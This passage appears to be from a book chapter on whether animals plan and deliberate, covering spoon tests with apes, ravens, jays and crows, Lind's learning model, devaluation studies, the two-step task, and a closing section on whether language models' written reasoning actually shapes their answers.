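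Tulving thought the two abilities belonged together, and he proposed a test of foresight that doesn't need language. It comes from an Estonian folk tale, retold in Science News' *Mental Leap*, about a girl who dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed in case the dream comes back. To pass the *spoon test*, an animal must take something useful from one place for later use in another. According to *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013), the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had suggested a similar arrangement in the 1920s, with a reward in one room, the means of getting it in another, and access to the two rooms at different times.

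The *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis* is that animals can't act for a need they don't feel now. On this view, a hungry ape may fetch a tool to get food, but an ape that has just eaten won't prepare for tomorrow's hunger. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) traces the hypothesis to a 1985 chapter by Doris Bischof-Köhler.

Passing the spoon test doesn't refute this hypothesis. The girl needed her spoon only at night, but she may have wanted the dessert all day. Zentall argues that experiments on jays, apes and ravens all contradict the hypothesis. His claim is too strong for the apes and ravens, because they had no reason to want the treat less when they chose a tool than when they used it.

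### Apes that kept their tools overnight

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, gave a version of the spoon test to bonobos and orangutans. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports that five of each took part. The apes first learned to get food from an apparatus by pushing a tube into it. In the test, they could see the apparatus but not reach it, and they could take a useful tool or several useless ones. A keeper then led each ape to a waiting room and removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later the ape could return to the apparatus, so to get the food it had to take the useful tool to the waiting room and bring it back.

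According to Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, an ape choosing at random had a 25% chance of picking the right tool, and the one-hour test had 16 trials. The apes did better than this baseline, both in that test and in a second experiment with a 14-hour delay. In a third experiment, they had to save a hook for reaching a bottle, and they succeeded even though they did not see the apparatus when they chose.

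Mulcahy and Call knew that the apes might have been repeating a rewarded choice. In a fourth experiment, new apes received food for coming back with the right tool, but there was nothing to use it on. If the earlier apes had carried tools only because doing so brought food, the new apes should have done it just as readily. They brought back the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials, and Mulcahy and Call concluded that the earlier apes had planned. But the comparison is weaker than it looks because the new apes hadn't been through the first three experiments, two of the four never tried to solve the problem, and the connection between the tool and the food was less obvious.

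### Jays that stored their breakfast

Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, tested where eight scrub-jays would hide food. Each morning for six days, each jay spent two hours in one of two compartments, alternating between one that always contained breakfast and one that never did. Science News' *Bird Plans* reports that the experimenters ground up the food so that the jays could eat it but not hide it. On the last evening, the experimenters unexpectedly gave the jays whole pine nuts, which they could hide in either compartment. The jays hid more in the one without breakfast.

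In a second experiment, the two compartments offered different kinds of food in the morning. The jays tended to hide in each compartment the food it usually lacked. Each jay could hide food only once in each experiment, so the birds can't have learned from earlier rewards where to put it. The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth told Science News that these were the first results in any animal to "unambiguously" meet the criteria for planning.

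Shettleworth later suggested that jays may instead tend to spread each kind of food as evenly as possible, so that a thief who finds one store doesn't get everything. Such a jay would put nuts where it had seldom found them, without thinking about breakfast. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, call this *compensatory caching*.

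Raby's experiments also didn't establish that the jays had no appetite for the nuts when they hid them. To address this, other experimenters let jays eat one food until they had little desire for it but still wanted other foods. These jays still preferred to hide the food they would need later, which is evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. However, they hid and recovered food several times, so they could have learned from one recovery what to hide the next time. The published successes can therefore be explained without planning, Raby's by compensatory caching and the later ones by learning at recovery.

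Amodio and colleagues tested a different species, Eurasian jays, using a design in which planning and compensatory caching predict opposite choices. Each bird spent nine mornings rotating through three compartments, one per day, with food present only every other day. Here is the schedule in their second experiment for birds that found food on the first day.

| Compartment | Days there | What the bird found | What it should expect next |
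|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 4, 7 | Food, nothing, food | Nothing, on day 10 |
| Second | 2, 5, 8 | Nothing, food, nothing | Food, on day 11 |
| Third | 3, 6, 9 | Food, nothing, food | Nothing, on day 12 |

A bird that plans ahead should hide food in the first compartment, and perhaps the third, because both will be empty on its next visit. A bird that compensates for past shortages should prefer the second, where it found food only once.

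The three jays on this schedule did neither. One hid 8, 7 and 7 items in the three compartments, another 9, 8 and 8, and the third 3, 2 and 2. Across all six birds, the explanation that they spread food evenly ended up with a probability of 72%, compared with 16% for compensatory caching and 0.2% for planning. In the first experiment, which used two kinds of food, the best explanation was that different birds liked different foods. Planning did about 140 times better than compensatory caching there, but slightly worse when one bird, Lisbon, was left out.

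These results don't support planning in Eurasian jays, but they are only weak evidence against it. Each bird had only one test per experiment, and in the first experiment one bird hid nothing and another hid a single item. The mornings lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours. To choose well, a bird that was planning also had to track a three-day cycle and a two-day cycle at once, which many people would find difficult. Amodio and colleagues therefore want someone to repeat both their study and Raby's.

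### Ravens that saved stones and bottle caps

Jays specialise in hiding food, so any foresight they have might be limited to that. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested ravens on two tasks unrelated to hiding food. Five adult ravens took part, according to Audubon's *Like Humans and Apes, Ravens Have the Foresight to Save Up*. They learned to drop a stone into a box to release food, and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. They also had five minutes to handle some other objects, which never earned them anything.

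Later, with no box in sight, each raven chose between the useful object and three useless ones, so chance was again 25%. Scientific American reports that the ravens picked the stone nearly 80% of the time when the box came back after 15 minutes. After a 17-hour wait, they picked the right tool 89% of the time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ravens offer new clues about how animal intelligence evolved* (2017). In other tests, the experimenters added a small piece of food that the ravens could eat at once, which lowered chance to 20%. In the last of these tests, the ravens still took the stone or bottle cap over 70% of the time, according to National Geographic's *We Knew Ravens Are Smart. But Not This Smart* (2017).

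Alex Taylor, who studies crows, told National Geographic that ravens might have a general ability to plan. Later that year, he and the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf published a criticism of the study. One problem was that the same object was the correct choice on trial after trial, so a raven could choose the stone because it had come to like stones, without considering what would happen next.

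*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which children saw a particular problem and then chose between two objects that they had reason to value, only one of which would solve it. Children under five chose at chance, although they could remember which problem they had seen. The same children could have passed an ordinary spoon test without any foresight, because only the right object is valuable in that test.

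### How a stone can gain value before it is used

Lind worked out in detail what an animal could do without foresight. His model is similar to programs that AI researchers have trained to play games, and it relies on conditioned reinforcement, the kind of learning that makes a dog work for a click. For every situation, the animal stores two kinds of value:

- *v* is the value of doing a particular thing in that situation, such as taking a stone when it sees one.
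- *w* is the value of being in that situation at all, such as the value of seeing the stone.

Suppose the animal does something in one situation and finds itself in another. It then changes both values of the first situation:

Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here Δ means "the change in". The new situation has an inborn value *u*′, which is high for food and zero for a box, and a learned value *w*′. The learning rate α sets how far the old value moves towards *u*′ + *w*′. The animal chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(β*v*), much as the beetle chose between routes round a wall.

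We can follow a raven's training using Lind's settings, in which α is 0.2, β is 1, good food is worth 6, and every action starts with a value of 1. (This example leaves out the small penalty Lind gives most actions.) On the first trial, the raven takes the stone and comes to the box. The box isn't food and has no learned value yet, so the value of taking the stone changes by 0.2 × (0 + 0 − 1) and falls to 0.8. The raven then drops the stone in and gets food, so the value of seeing the box rises by 0.2 × (6 − 0), to 1.2.

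On the second trial, taking the stone leads to a box that is now worth 1.2, so the value of taking the stone rises by 0.2 × (1.2 − 0.8), from 0.8 to 0.88. It keeps rising after that, even though food never directly follows taking a stone.

The last two columns of the table show what the raven would do in a test at each stage. It has already tried the three useless objects five times each without reward, so the value of taking one has fallen to 0.33. The small treat has a value of 2.

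| Training trials | Value of seeing the box | Value of taking the stone | Chance of choosing the stone | Chance with a small treat on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% | 19% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 35% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 | 37% | 17% |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.90 | 62% | 37% |
| 10 | 5.36 | 3.85 | 92% | 80% |
| 20 | 5.93 | 5.60 | 98% | 96% |

After ten trials, the raven usually takes the stone and leaves the treat. It is only comparing values learned from past experience, though the choice looks like self-control for the sake of a better meal later. It has no information about when the box will return, or even that it will. A long wait makes little difference because these values are long-term memories, just as a dog that has learned to give its paw still remembers how the next day.

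The second equation is essential. If the raven learned the value of actions only from the food that directly followed them, taking the stone would have a value of only 0.11 after ten trials. Lind also tested this simpler kind of learning, and it reproduced neither the ape nor the raven results. An experimenter who rules out only the simplest form of conditioning therefore leaves more complex forms as possible explanations.

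### How well the model fits, and what it leaves out

Lind put 500 simulated animals through the training and tests of both studies, with the same settings throughout. They chose the useful objects much more often than chance would predict, and they did better in the raven study than in the ape study, as the real animals had. In the model, the gap comes from differences in training. The ravens had at least 35 practice trials with the bottle cap and had learned that the other objects were useless. The apes had as few as five practice trials with the hook and no such experience with the other objects.

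Like the real ravens, the simulated ravens also did worse when they had to wait and were offered a treat, then did almost perfectly when they could use the object at once. The rewards continued during the tests, so both the real and simulated ravens could keep learning.

The fit wasn't perfect. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones did, perhaps because the real birds had grown up with people and experiments. The match was worst for Mulcahy and Call's fourth experiment, where the simulated apes carried the tool back more often than the real ones. Lind points out that a larger penalty for carrying would reduce the difference. That may be right, but if the penalty has to be changed to fit this one result, the model hasn't predicted it.

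The model also doesn't cover the jays. It doesn't include hunger or fullness, and Lind says it cannot currently explain the behaviour of specialist food-hiders.

Lind concludes that associative learning can't be ruled out as a full explanation of the ape and raven results. The simulations support this modest claim, but they don't show that the animals learned this way, because Lind didn't compare his model with a model of an animal that plans. A planner would also take the stone most of the time, so the ravens' high scores are only weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

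One reply to the learning explanation came in 2018 from Osvath and Kabadayi, who defend the planning explanation. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what one can currently sense, in areas where one has no inborn tendency. Lind replies that his model meets this definition even though it can't imagine different outcomes. If he is right, the definition is too broad to settle whether an animal chooses because of an outcome it represents.

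Several years before Lind's model, Osvath and Persson made a different argument, about an experiment in which Valérie Dufour and Elisabeth Sterck used many rewards to train chimpanzees to trade a particular object for food. The chimpanzees failed when they had to collect the object an hour before the trade. Osvath and Persson argued that animals guided only by past rewards would have collected it anyway. But chimpanzees that planned should have collected it too, so the failure is a problem for both explanations. Osvath and Persson then trained two chimpanzees and two orangutans, which learned the trade in 5 to 14 trials. Both species could manage a delayed trade, but this success also doesn't show whether they planned or were guided by past rewards.

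An earlier study by Mathias and Helena Osvath, which Lind didn't simulate, may be harder to explain by associative learning. Chimpanzees and orangutans gave up a favourite treat for a tool that would get them a larger reward later. The researchers included a control to check whether the apes valued the tool only because of past rewards, and concluded that learned associations alone couldn't explain the results.

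### Crows choosing among several useful tools

The best way to control for learned value is to make every tool valuable and vary which one will be needed. Boeckle and colleagues did this with New Caledonian crows. Their team included Taylor and Suddendorf as well as researchers more inclined to credit animals with planning, and they preregistered their method.

The crows learned to use a stick to get food out of a tube, a stone to collapse a platform in a box, and a hook-shaped stick to work a food dispenser. They then learned a sequence in which a crow saw, for a minute, one apparatus with food in it and then moved to another compartment. Five minutes later it could take one of five things: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a piece of food. Ten minutes after that, it could go back to the apparatus.

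| Condition | What the crow saw | Food offered with the tools | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | Tube with meat | Apple | Stick |
| 2 (training) | Tube with apple | Meat | Meat |
| 3 (test) | Platform box with meat | Apple | Stone |
| 4 (test) | Dispenser with meat | Apple | Hook |

The crows preferred meat to apple, so in the second condition taking the meat at once was better than saving the stick. Nine crows began the training. Three never learned to use the tools well enough and two failed the first two conditions, leaving four for the test. Each crow alternated between the platform box and the dispenser, with five trials of each. By then the stick had brought more food than any other tool, so a crow that simply took the most rewarding object would have kept taking the stick.

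With five things to choose from, a crow picking at random would score 2 out of 10 on average. The crows scored 9, 7, 7 and 3. A crow picking at random would score at least 7 in fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten choices.

But figures other than 20% are also reasonable for chance. A crow that always took the stone would have scored 5, enough to count as better than random under the researchers' rule. A crow that had learned to avoid the stick and chose randomly between the stone and the hook would score at least 7 about 17% of the time. Still, at least three out of four such crows would score that high only about 2% of the time, so most of the successful choices probably depended on which apparatus the crows had seen.

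That is strong evidence against the explanation that worked for the ravens. Suppose a planning crow picks the right tool 80% of the time and a crow without any relevant information picks it 20% of the time. A score of 7 out of 10 then favours planning by 4⁷ ÷ 4³, or 256 to 1. (By the same calculation, the crow that scored 3 was 256 times more likely to be guessing.)

But another rival explanation might predict the crows' choices as well as planning does. In training, each crow had learned which tool went with which apparatus. If remembering the platform box made a crow reach for a stone, it too might be right 80% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. Such a crow uses a memory from five minutes earlier but doesn't need to represent what will happen ten minutes later. Lind's model can't produce this behaviour in its present form, because the apparatus is out of sight when the crow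 chooses, but a similar model could if it treated a recent memory as part of the situation.

Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is unlikely to explain the results but say they can't completely rule it out. They suggest removing or destroying the apparatus while the crow watches. A crow that expects to use the stone later should now take the apple, while one that only associates the apparatus with stones may take the stone anyway.

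### Preparing for two outcomes at once

In all these experiments, the animal could prepare for a single event. People also prepare for events that can't both happen, as when someone packs sunscreen and a raincoat for the same afternoon. Redshaw and Suddendorf tested this with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter dropped a reward in at the top, and it came out of one of two openings at the bottom. Four-year-old children immediately covered both openings with their hands, while two-year-olds and great apes mostly covered one.

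In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 12 elephants in Thailand. An elephant can cover both openings by putting the tip of its trunk under one and curving the rest under the other. Covering only one should catch half the food. Each elephant had at least 177 trials alone and about as many in pairs.

Eight elephants covered both openings at least once, but only one, Nammei, did so with any regularity. She first did it after 205 trials. In her later trials, she covered both openings 46% of the time and got the food 61.5% of the time, significantly more than half.

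Nammei's discovery resembles the way Morgan's dog learned to open the gate. Nammei already tended to curve her trunk, but she usually put the tip under the left opening, so the curve wasn't under anything. She first covered both openings when she stood on the right beside a partner. Her position may have led her to put the tip under the right opening, which brought the curve under the left one. Hope and colleagues think she probably learned by trial and error that covering both brought more food.

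The other elephants' failure doesn't show that they couldn't imagine both outcomes. The movement was awkward, and even Nammei caught only 20 of the 42 pieces that fell into the curve of her trunk. If she never missed at the tip, covering both openings would have earned her food about 74% of the time instead of 50%. That is about one extra small piece of apple every four trials, which may be too little to motivate an animal that can eat 250 kilograms of food a day.

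Other results suggest that the task can fail to detect an ability. Three-year-old children covered both openings about as often as four-year-olds once someone had shown them both strategies. Hope and colleagues also cite unpublished work in which 4 of 21 chimpanzees covered both on their first attempt. In an experiment by Jan Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees had to steady trays of food to keep a falling rock from tipping them over. They were more likely to steady both trays when the rock could land on either one than when they could tell where it would land. Hope and colleagues note that Redshaw has questioned how to interpret this result.

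### A checklist for a convincing experiment

No experiment so far has excluded every other explanation. A better one would follow the rules that came out of the wasp experiments, such as testing many individuals on a task that their bodies can manage, and would add these precautions:

1. Choose a preparation that the species doesn't make by instinct. If the animal is a natural hoarder, test all the individuals in the same season and vary only what they have reason to expect.
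2. Before the animal prepares, let it eat the food in question until it no longer wants it, and offer it a choice of foods to check.
3. Give all the tools the same history of reward, and change which one will be useful from trial to trial.
4. Analyse each animal's first choice separately, and include some tests without rewards, so that the animal can't learn the answer during the test.
5. On some trials, cancel the future event in front of the animal. Compare these with trials in which something equally noticeable happens but the event can still go ahead.
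6. Run a learning model beforehand with the same number of training trials that the animals will have. If it predicts the same choices as planning does, redesign the test.
7. Work out the chance score for an animal with a favourite object or a simple habit as well as for one that picks at random.
8. Make the reward worth the effort.
9. Have another laboratory repeat the experiment.

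## Telling deliberation from habit

A woman who has just moved house may drive to her old one after work out of *habit*, a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the current value of its outcome. Working out which road leads to her new home would have been *deliberation*, which means comparing possible actions by their expected outcomes before acting. A passenger who didn't know about the move couldn't tell which she was doing. Similarly, we can't tell whether the crows that picked the right tool deliberated, because the sight of a particular apparatus may have triggered a learned choice.

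### Spoiling the food

An experimenter can use *outcome devaluation* to test whether a rat presses a lever because the rat represents the food that will follow. Once the rat has learned to press for sugar pellets, she lets it eat some away from the lever and then makes it ill, until it no longer wants them. She then returns the lever but withholds the pellets. A rat that was pressing to get pellets should now press less, while a rat pressing from habit should carry on, because pressing has never led to anything bad. Delivering pellets would ruin the test, because even a rat pressing from habit could then learn that pressing brings something unpleasant.

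Lind's simulated ravens would fail this test. In his model, the value of an action changes only when the animal performs it, so falling ill elsewhere would not change the value of pressing. An animal that passes must therefore be using more than the kind of learning that could explain the ravens' choice of stones.

Rats can pass a test that distinguishes deliberation from habit. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then taught some rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and the others to dislike the free food. When tested, the first group pressed less. A general feeling of sickness can't explain the difference, because both groups had learned to dislike one of the foods, and a later check showed that the two dislikes were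 about equally strong. The rats must have learned which food pressing produced and combined that knowledge with their new distaste for that food.

In a stricter version, a rat has two levers that produce different foods, and the experimenter spoils one food. If the rat then presses less for the spoiled food but still presses for the other, it hasn't just lost interest in levers.

In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food and then put some of them off the food. Rats that had earned 100 pellets then pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food. Lever pressing apparently began as a way to get food and became a habit with practice. An experimenter who tested only the well-practised rats might have wrongly concluded that rats never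 take outcomes into account.

### When habits fail to form

Later experimenters haven't always found this change. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) gave rats long training in which food depended on the number of presses. The rats remained sensitive to the value of the food, and their sensitivity seemed to grow with practice.

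The effect is harder still to produce in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were full. Those with three days of training kept pressing for that snack more than those with one day. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures to produce habits through extra practice, including two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. In one of the other three, people pressed a left or right pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to that wrist. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock machine and told them so. The extra practice didn't make people more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal.

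Two later teams also failed to reproduce the effect of longer training. Most people in both groups went on pressing for the snack they had just eaten, so the teams suggested that the task produces habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they may have been saving it for later.

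The earlier teams had checked that people liked the snack less after eating it, but the average rating can fall even if some people like it as much as before. Suppose ten people rate a snack 8 out of 10 beforehand. If six drop to 3 and four stay at 8, the average falls to 5, but those four would still have good reason to keep pressing because they want the snack as much as ever.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore used money, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the player money. Most of their 107 students adjusted their behaviour, whether they had trained for one day or three. Habit-like pressing was more common among students for whom the devaluation had worked less well, and among those who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same link with weak devaluation when they reanalysed the two earlier teams' data. These correlations can't show why each person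 kept pressing, but they make it risky to call someone's behaviour a habit without checking whether that person still wants the outcome.

Even so, people form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game, played in daily life, in which longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. Robert Hardwick and colleagues revealed habits another way, by forcing people to respond very quickly. The same people chose according to their goals when they had more time. A person may therefore have a habit and override it, as the driver does if she remembers the move before reaching the junction.

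Passing a devaluation test is stronger evidence of deliberation than failing it is of habit, because a subject can also fail if it still finds the outcome attractive or didn't notice the change in its value.

### The two-step task

Devaluation usually allows only one useful test per subject, because the change is no longer new to the subject after that. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game that repeatedly creates a similar conflict between habit and deliberation.

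On each turn, the player chooses between two symbols, which we can call A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time. B does the reverse. Each screen then gives the player some chance of winning money, and these chances drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning. (In the real game, each screen offers a second choice, which this example leaves out.)

Suppose a player thinks each screen has a 0.5 chance of giving a win. She picks A, lands on blue against the odds, and wins. After each turn, she moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards 1 if she won or towards 0 if she lost.

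- A habit learner gives the credit to A, whose value rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. B stays at 0.5, so she should choose A again.
- A planner gives the credit to the blue screen, which rises to 0.6. A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. She should switch to B, which she didn't choose, because B is the better way to reach blue.

The table shows how often each would choose A again after each kind of turn, if they choose in proportion to e^(5 × value).

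| What happened after choosing A | Habit learner repeats A | Planner repeats A |
|---|---|---|
| Pink (common), win | 62% | 55% |
| Blue (rare), win | 62% | 45% |
| Pink (common), no win | 38% | 45% |
| Blue (rare), no win | 38% | 55% |

The habit learner's next choice depends only on whether she won, while the planner's also depends on how she reached that outcome. A single switch after a rare win favours planning by only 0.55 ÷ 0.38, or about 1.5 to 1, so the experimenter needs many turns to tell the two apart.

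Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 turns each and found that, as a group, they used both habit and planning. Winning made people more likely to repeat a choice, but this effect also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen. In the best-fitting model, the typical player weighted habit-style values at 61% and planned values at 39%. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region linked with learning from reward, reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched people's choices. The researchers had expected it to follow the habit learner's values alone, so the result complicated the usual picture of two separate systems.

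### Habits that look like planning

The pattern in the planner's column is good evidence of planning only if no simpler method produces it. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated two players that produce it without ever working out where A or B leads.

One player uses the last turn as a signal, learning to choose A after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and B after a win on blue or a loss on pink. After the rare win in the example, it picks B, as the planner does. A commuter could similarly learn "if there's a queue at the bridge, take the tunnel" without a mental map of the roads.

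The other player keeps estimating which screen is currently the good one and responds to each estimate in a fixed way. In a simplified game, it won about as often as the planner. It represents something hidden about the world, but it isn't deliberating, because it doesn't compare the outcomes of its two options.

Akam and colleagues also found that planning helps little in the original game. With the best settings for each, the planner won on 55.7% of turns and a simple habit learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. This gives players little reason to plan, especially animals, which can't be told the rules. In the simplified game, where good and bad options differed more clearly, the planner won on 64.9% of turns and the habit learner on 59.4%.

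But in the simplified game, even the plain habit learner seemed to plan. It tended to prefer A strongly when A was the better option, and choosing the better option made common wins more frequent. So common wins often came when the learner already had a strong preference and was likely to repeat its choice anyway. Adding a term to the statistical analysis removed this false sign of planning.

Examining earlier turns helps to identify the player that uses the last turn as a signal, because those turns have no separate effect on its choice, whereas a planner builds up its estimates gradually. The player that tracks the good screen is harder to tell from a planner, and Akam and colleagues could do so only by fitting both models to the full series of choices.

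A more direct remedy is to change the game. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version that occasionally swaps the routes, so that A now usually leads to blue. A player with the rule "after a win on blue, choose B" will then choose wrongly, while a planner who notices the swap can recalculate and choose A. A player could in theory learn a separate set of rules for each arrangement, but would still have to work out which arrangement applied.

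Akam and colleagues accept that people who hear the rules in advance do plan in the original game. But the two-step task and devaluation may not measure quite the same thing. In an exploratory analysis, the phone-game study linked habit-style learning to *more* sensitivity to devaluation, and found no link between planning-style learning and either result.

### Language models in the same game

A language model can play the two-step task in text, and its choices can resemble people's. Researchers made Centaur by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts human choices well, and its developers propose it as a step towards a single theory of the mind.

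Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that Centaur was trained to reproduce human choices, so we should expect a good match however it works inside. They gave other language models information about the structure of the two-step task, without training them on the task. These models matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. A match with human choices is therefore weak evidence that a model chooses the way people do. The people in these experiments also used a mixture of methods, so even a perfect imitation of them wouldn't show that a model deliberated on any particular turn.

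Devaluation could provide a more direct test. Experimenters sometimes tell people that an outcome has lost its value, and they could do the same with a model. Suppose a model has learned over many turns that one door leads to gold coins and another to silver. The experimenter announces that gold is now worthless, doesn't mention the doors, and stops showing the model what it collects. A model that immediately switches to the silver door has combined the announcement with what it learned earlier. To rule out a tendency to avoid anything connected with the word "gold", the experimenter should sometimes announce that gold has doubled in value.

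### Looking both ways

Deliberation takes time, so some researchers look at what happens before the choice. In the 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman watched rats choose between a black door with food behind it and a white door with none. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* describes how the rats turned their heads from one door to the other while they were learning, as if considering which to take. Tolman called this *vicarious trial and error* because he thought the rats were trying out each option in their minds.

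*The hippocampus and exploration* summarises an earlier account of three phases in how a rat learns to choose. The rat first chooses more or less at random, without looking back and forth. It then starts to pause and look while its choices improve. It stops pausing once it performs as well as it can. This pattern would make sense if the rat deliberated until it had a reliable habit.

Brendan Hasz and David Redish adapted the two-step task for rats in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* (2018), and scored how much each rat paused and turned its head. At the first choice point, the laps fell into two clear groups, with and without looking back and forth. The rats looked back and forth more on eight of the first ten laps of a session than they did after lap 50. They also did so less as they repeated the same choice, which fits a shift from deliberation to habit.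 The published abstract mistakenly said that the behaviour "increased" with repetition, and Hasz and Redish changed the word to "decreased" in *Corrigendum* (2018). At the second choice point, the rats paused more only after an unexpected transition.

People do something similar. According to *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, people moving through a virtual world paused longer and turned further when it was hard to decide whether to accept an offer.

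However, an animal could also dither because two habits are nearly equal in strength. Two people who meet in a corridor may step left and right together several times without either of them weighing up which side is better. A pause therefore shows that a choice is unsettled, but not whether the animal is deliberating.

Brain recordings help distinguish deliberation from habit. The hippocampus contains *place cells*, neurons that are most active when a rat is in a particular spot. Once researchers know which spot each cell responds to, they can estimate what place the activity represents at any moment. Adam Johnson and Redish used this method with rats at a choice point in *Neural ensembles in CA3 transiently encode paths forward of the animal at a decision point* (2007). While a rat paused, the place represented sometimes moved ahead of it, down one path and then the other. In 2009 Matthijs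 van der Meer and Redish reported that neurons in the ventral striatum that responded to reward were also active at the choice point, before the rat had received anything. An animal would have to represent possible paths and expected rewards in order to deliberate.

That still doesn't show that the rat compared the two paths. In 2020 Kenneth Kay and colleagues found hippocampal activity alternating between possible paths about eight times a second while rats were running, so the alternation isn't limited to moments of doubt. To show that the sweeps affect the choice, experimenters would have to disrupt or change them and see whether the rat chose differently.

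### Declining a hard question

An animal that deliberates might also notice when it can't tell which option is better. In *The uncertain response in the bottlenosed dolphin* (1995), David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of exactly 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let it skip to an easier trial. The dolphin used the third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, where it often made mistakes. It also wavered between the paddles on these trials, whereas on easy ones it swam to its chosen paddle so fast that it splashed the equipment.

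The simplest explanation is that the dolphin learned a third category. Suppose that for tones near the boundary, pressing either main paddle has earned a fish half the time, while skipping has led to a fish 70% of the time after a short wait. The dolphin would then skip these tones because of stored values alone, without needing any insight into its own uncertainty.

Smith and colleagues later tried to rule out the explanation from stored values by giving monkeys feedback only after every four trials, in a scrambled order. The monkeys couldn't easily connect a reward with a particular stimulus, yet one of them still declined the trials it found difficult. This makes the explanation less likely, though the result depends heavily on a single animal.

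In Robert Hampton's *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (2001), a monkey saw a picture, waited, and then usually chose whether to take a memory test. On the other trials, it had to take the test. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a pellet, which the monkeys liked less. The monkey had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so its choice couldn't depend on how hard the test looked.

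Suppose a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four. It will be right on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of forced tests. If it declines tests at random, it will also be right on 70% of the tests it chooses to take. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will be right on all of them. Both of Hampton's monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on forced ones. They also usually declined when he hadn't shown them a picture, though a monkey could learn to treat the missing picture as a signal to decline.

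So the monkeys' choices depended on something related to whether they remembered. That could be the strength of the memory, drowsiness, or how well they had been paying attention. Hampton has pointed out that an animal might also use its own hesitation as a cue. An animal could respond to a weak memory without having any thoughts about it, much as a car's fuel light responds to a low tank. Declining shows that an animal can use some information about its own state to guide its behaviour, but it may not have compared any outcomes.

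### Does written reasoning produce the answer?

Many language models produce reasoning text, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is only behaviour, even though it looks like deliberation, so a judge has to ask whether it affects the answer and whether it mentions any other influences.

Switching it on helps with some tasks. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player makes between 2 and 15 tries, then has to name the 90% button. Each red multiplies the odds in favour of a button by 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and each green by 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. One green therefore outweighs two reds, which a player who only counts reds would miss.

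The best possible player would win 67.8% of these games. People won about 61%, and so did the best language models. In eight models tested with less and more reasoning, the extra reasoning cut losses from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from choosing poor buttons to try by only 3.0 points. After 15 tries without extended reasoning, the button that OpenAI's GPT-5 named had an average 52% chance of being right, given the evidence. With extended reasoning, that rose to 80%.

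This is what we would expect if the model used the text to combine evidence. But a model might also benefit from extra computing steps, whatever the text says. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, or replaced it with a row of dots. The dots didn't help, so the extra steps alone couldn't explain the benefit. Altering the reasoning often changed the answer on some tasks, but on others the model usually gave the same answer anyway. A single model can therefore use its written reasoning on one task and largely ignore it on another.

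### Does it report what influenced the answer?

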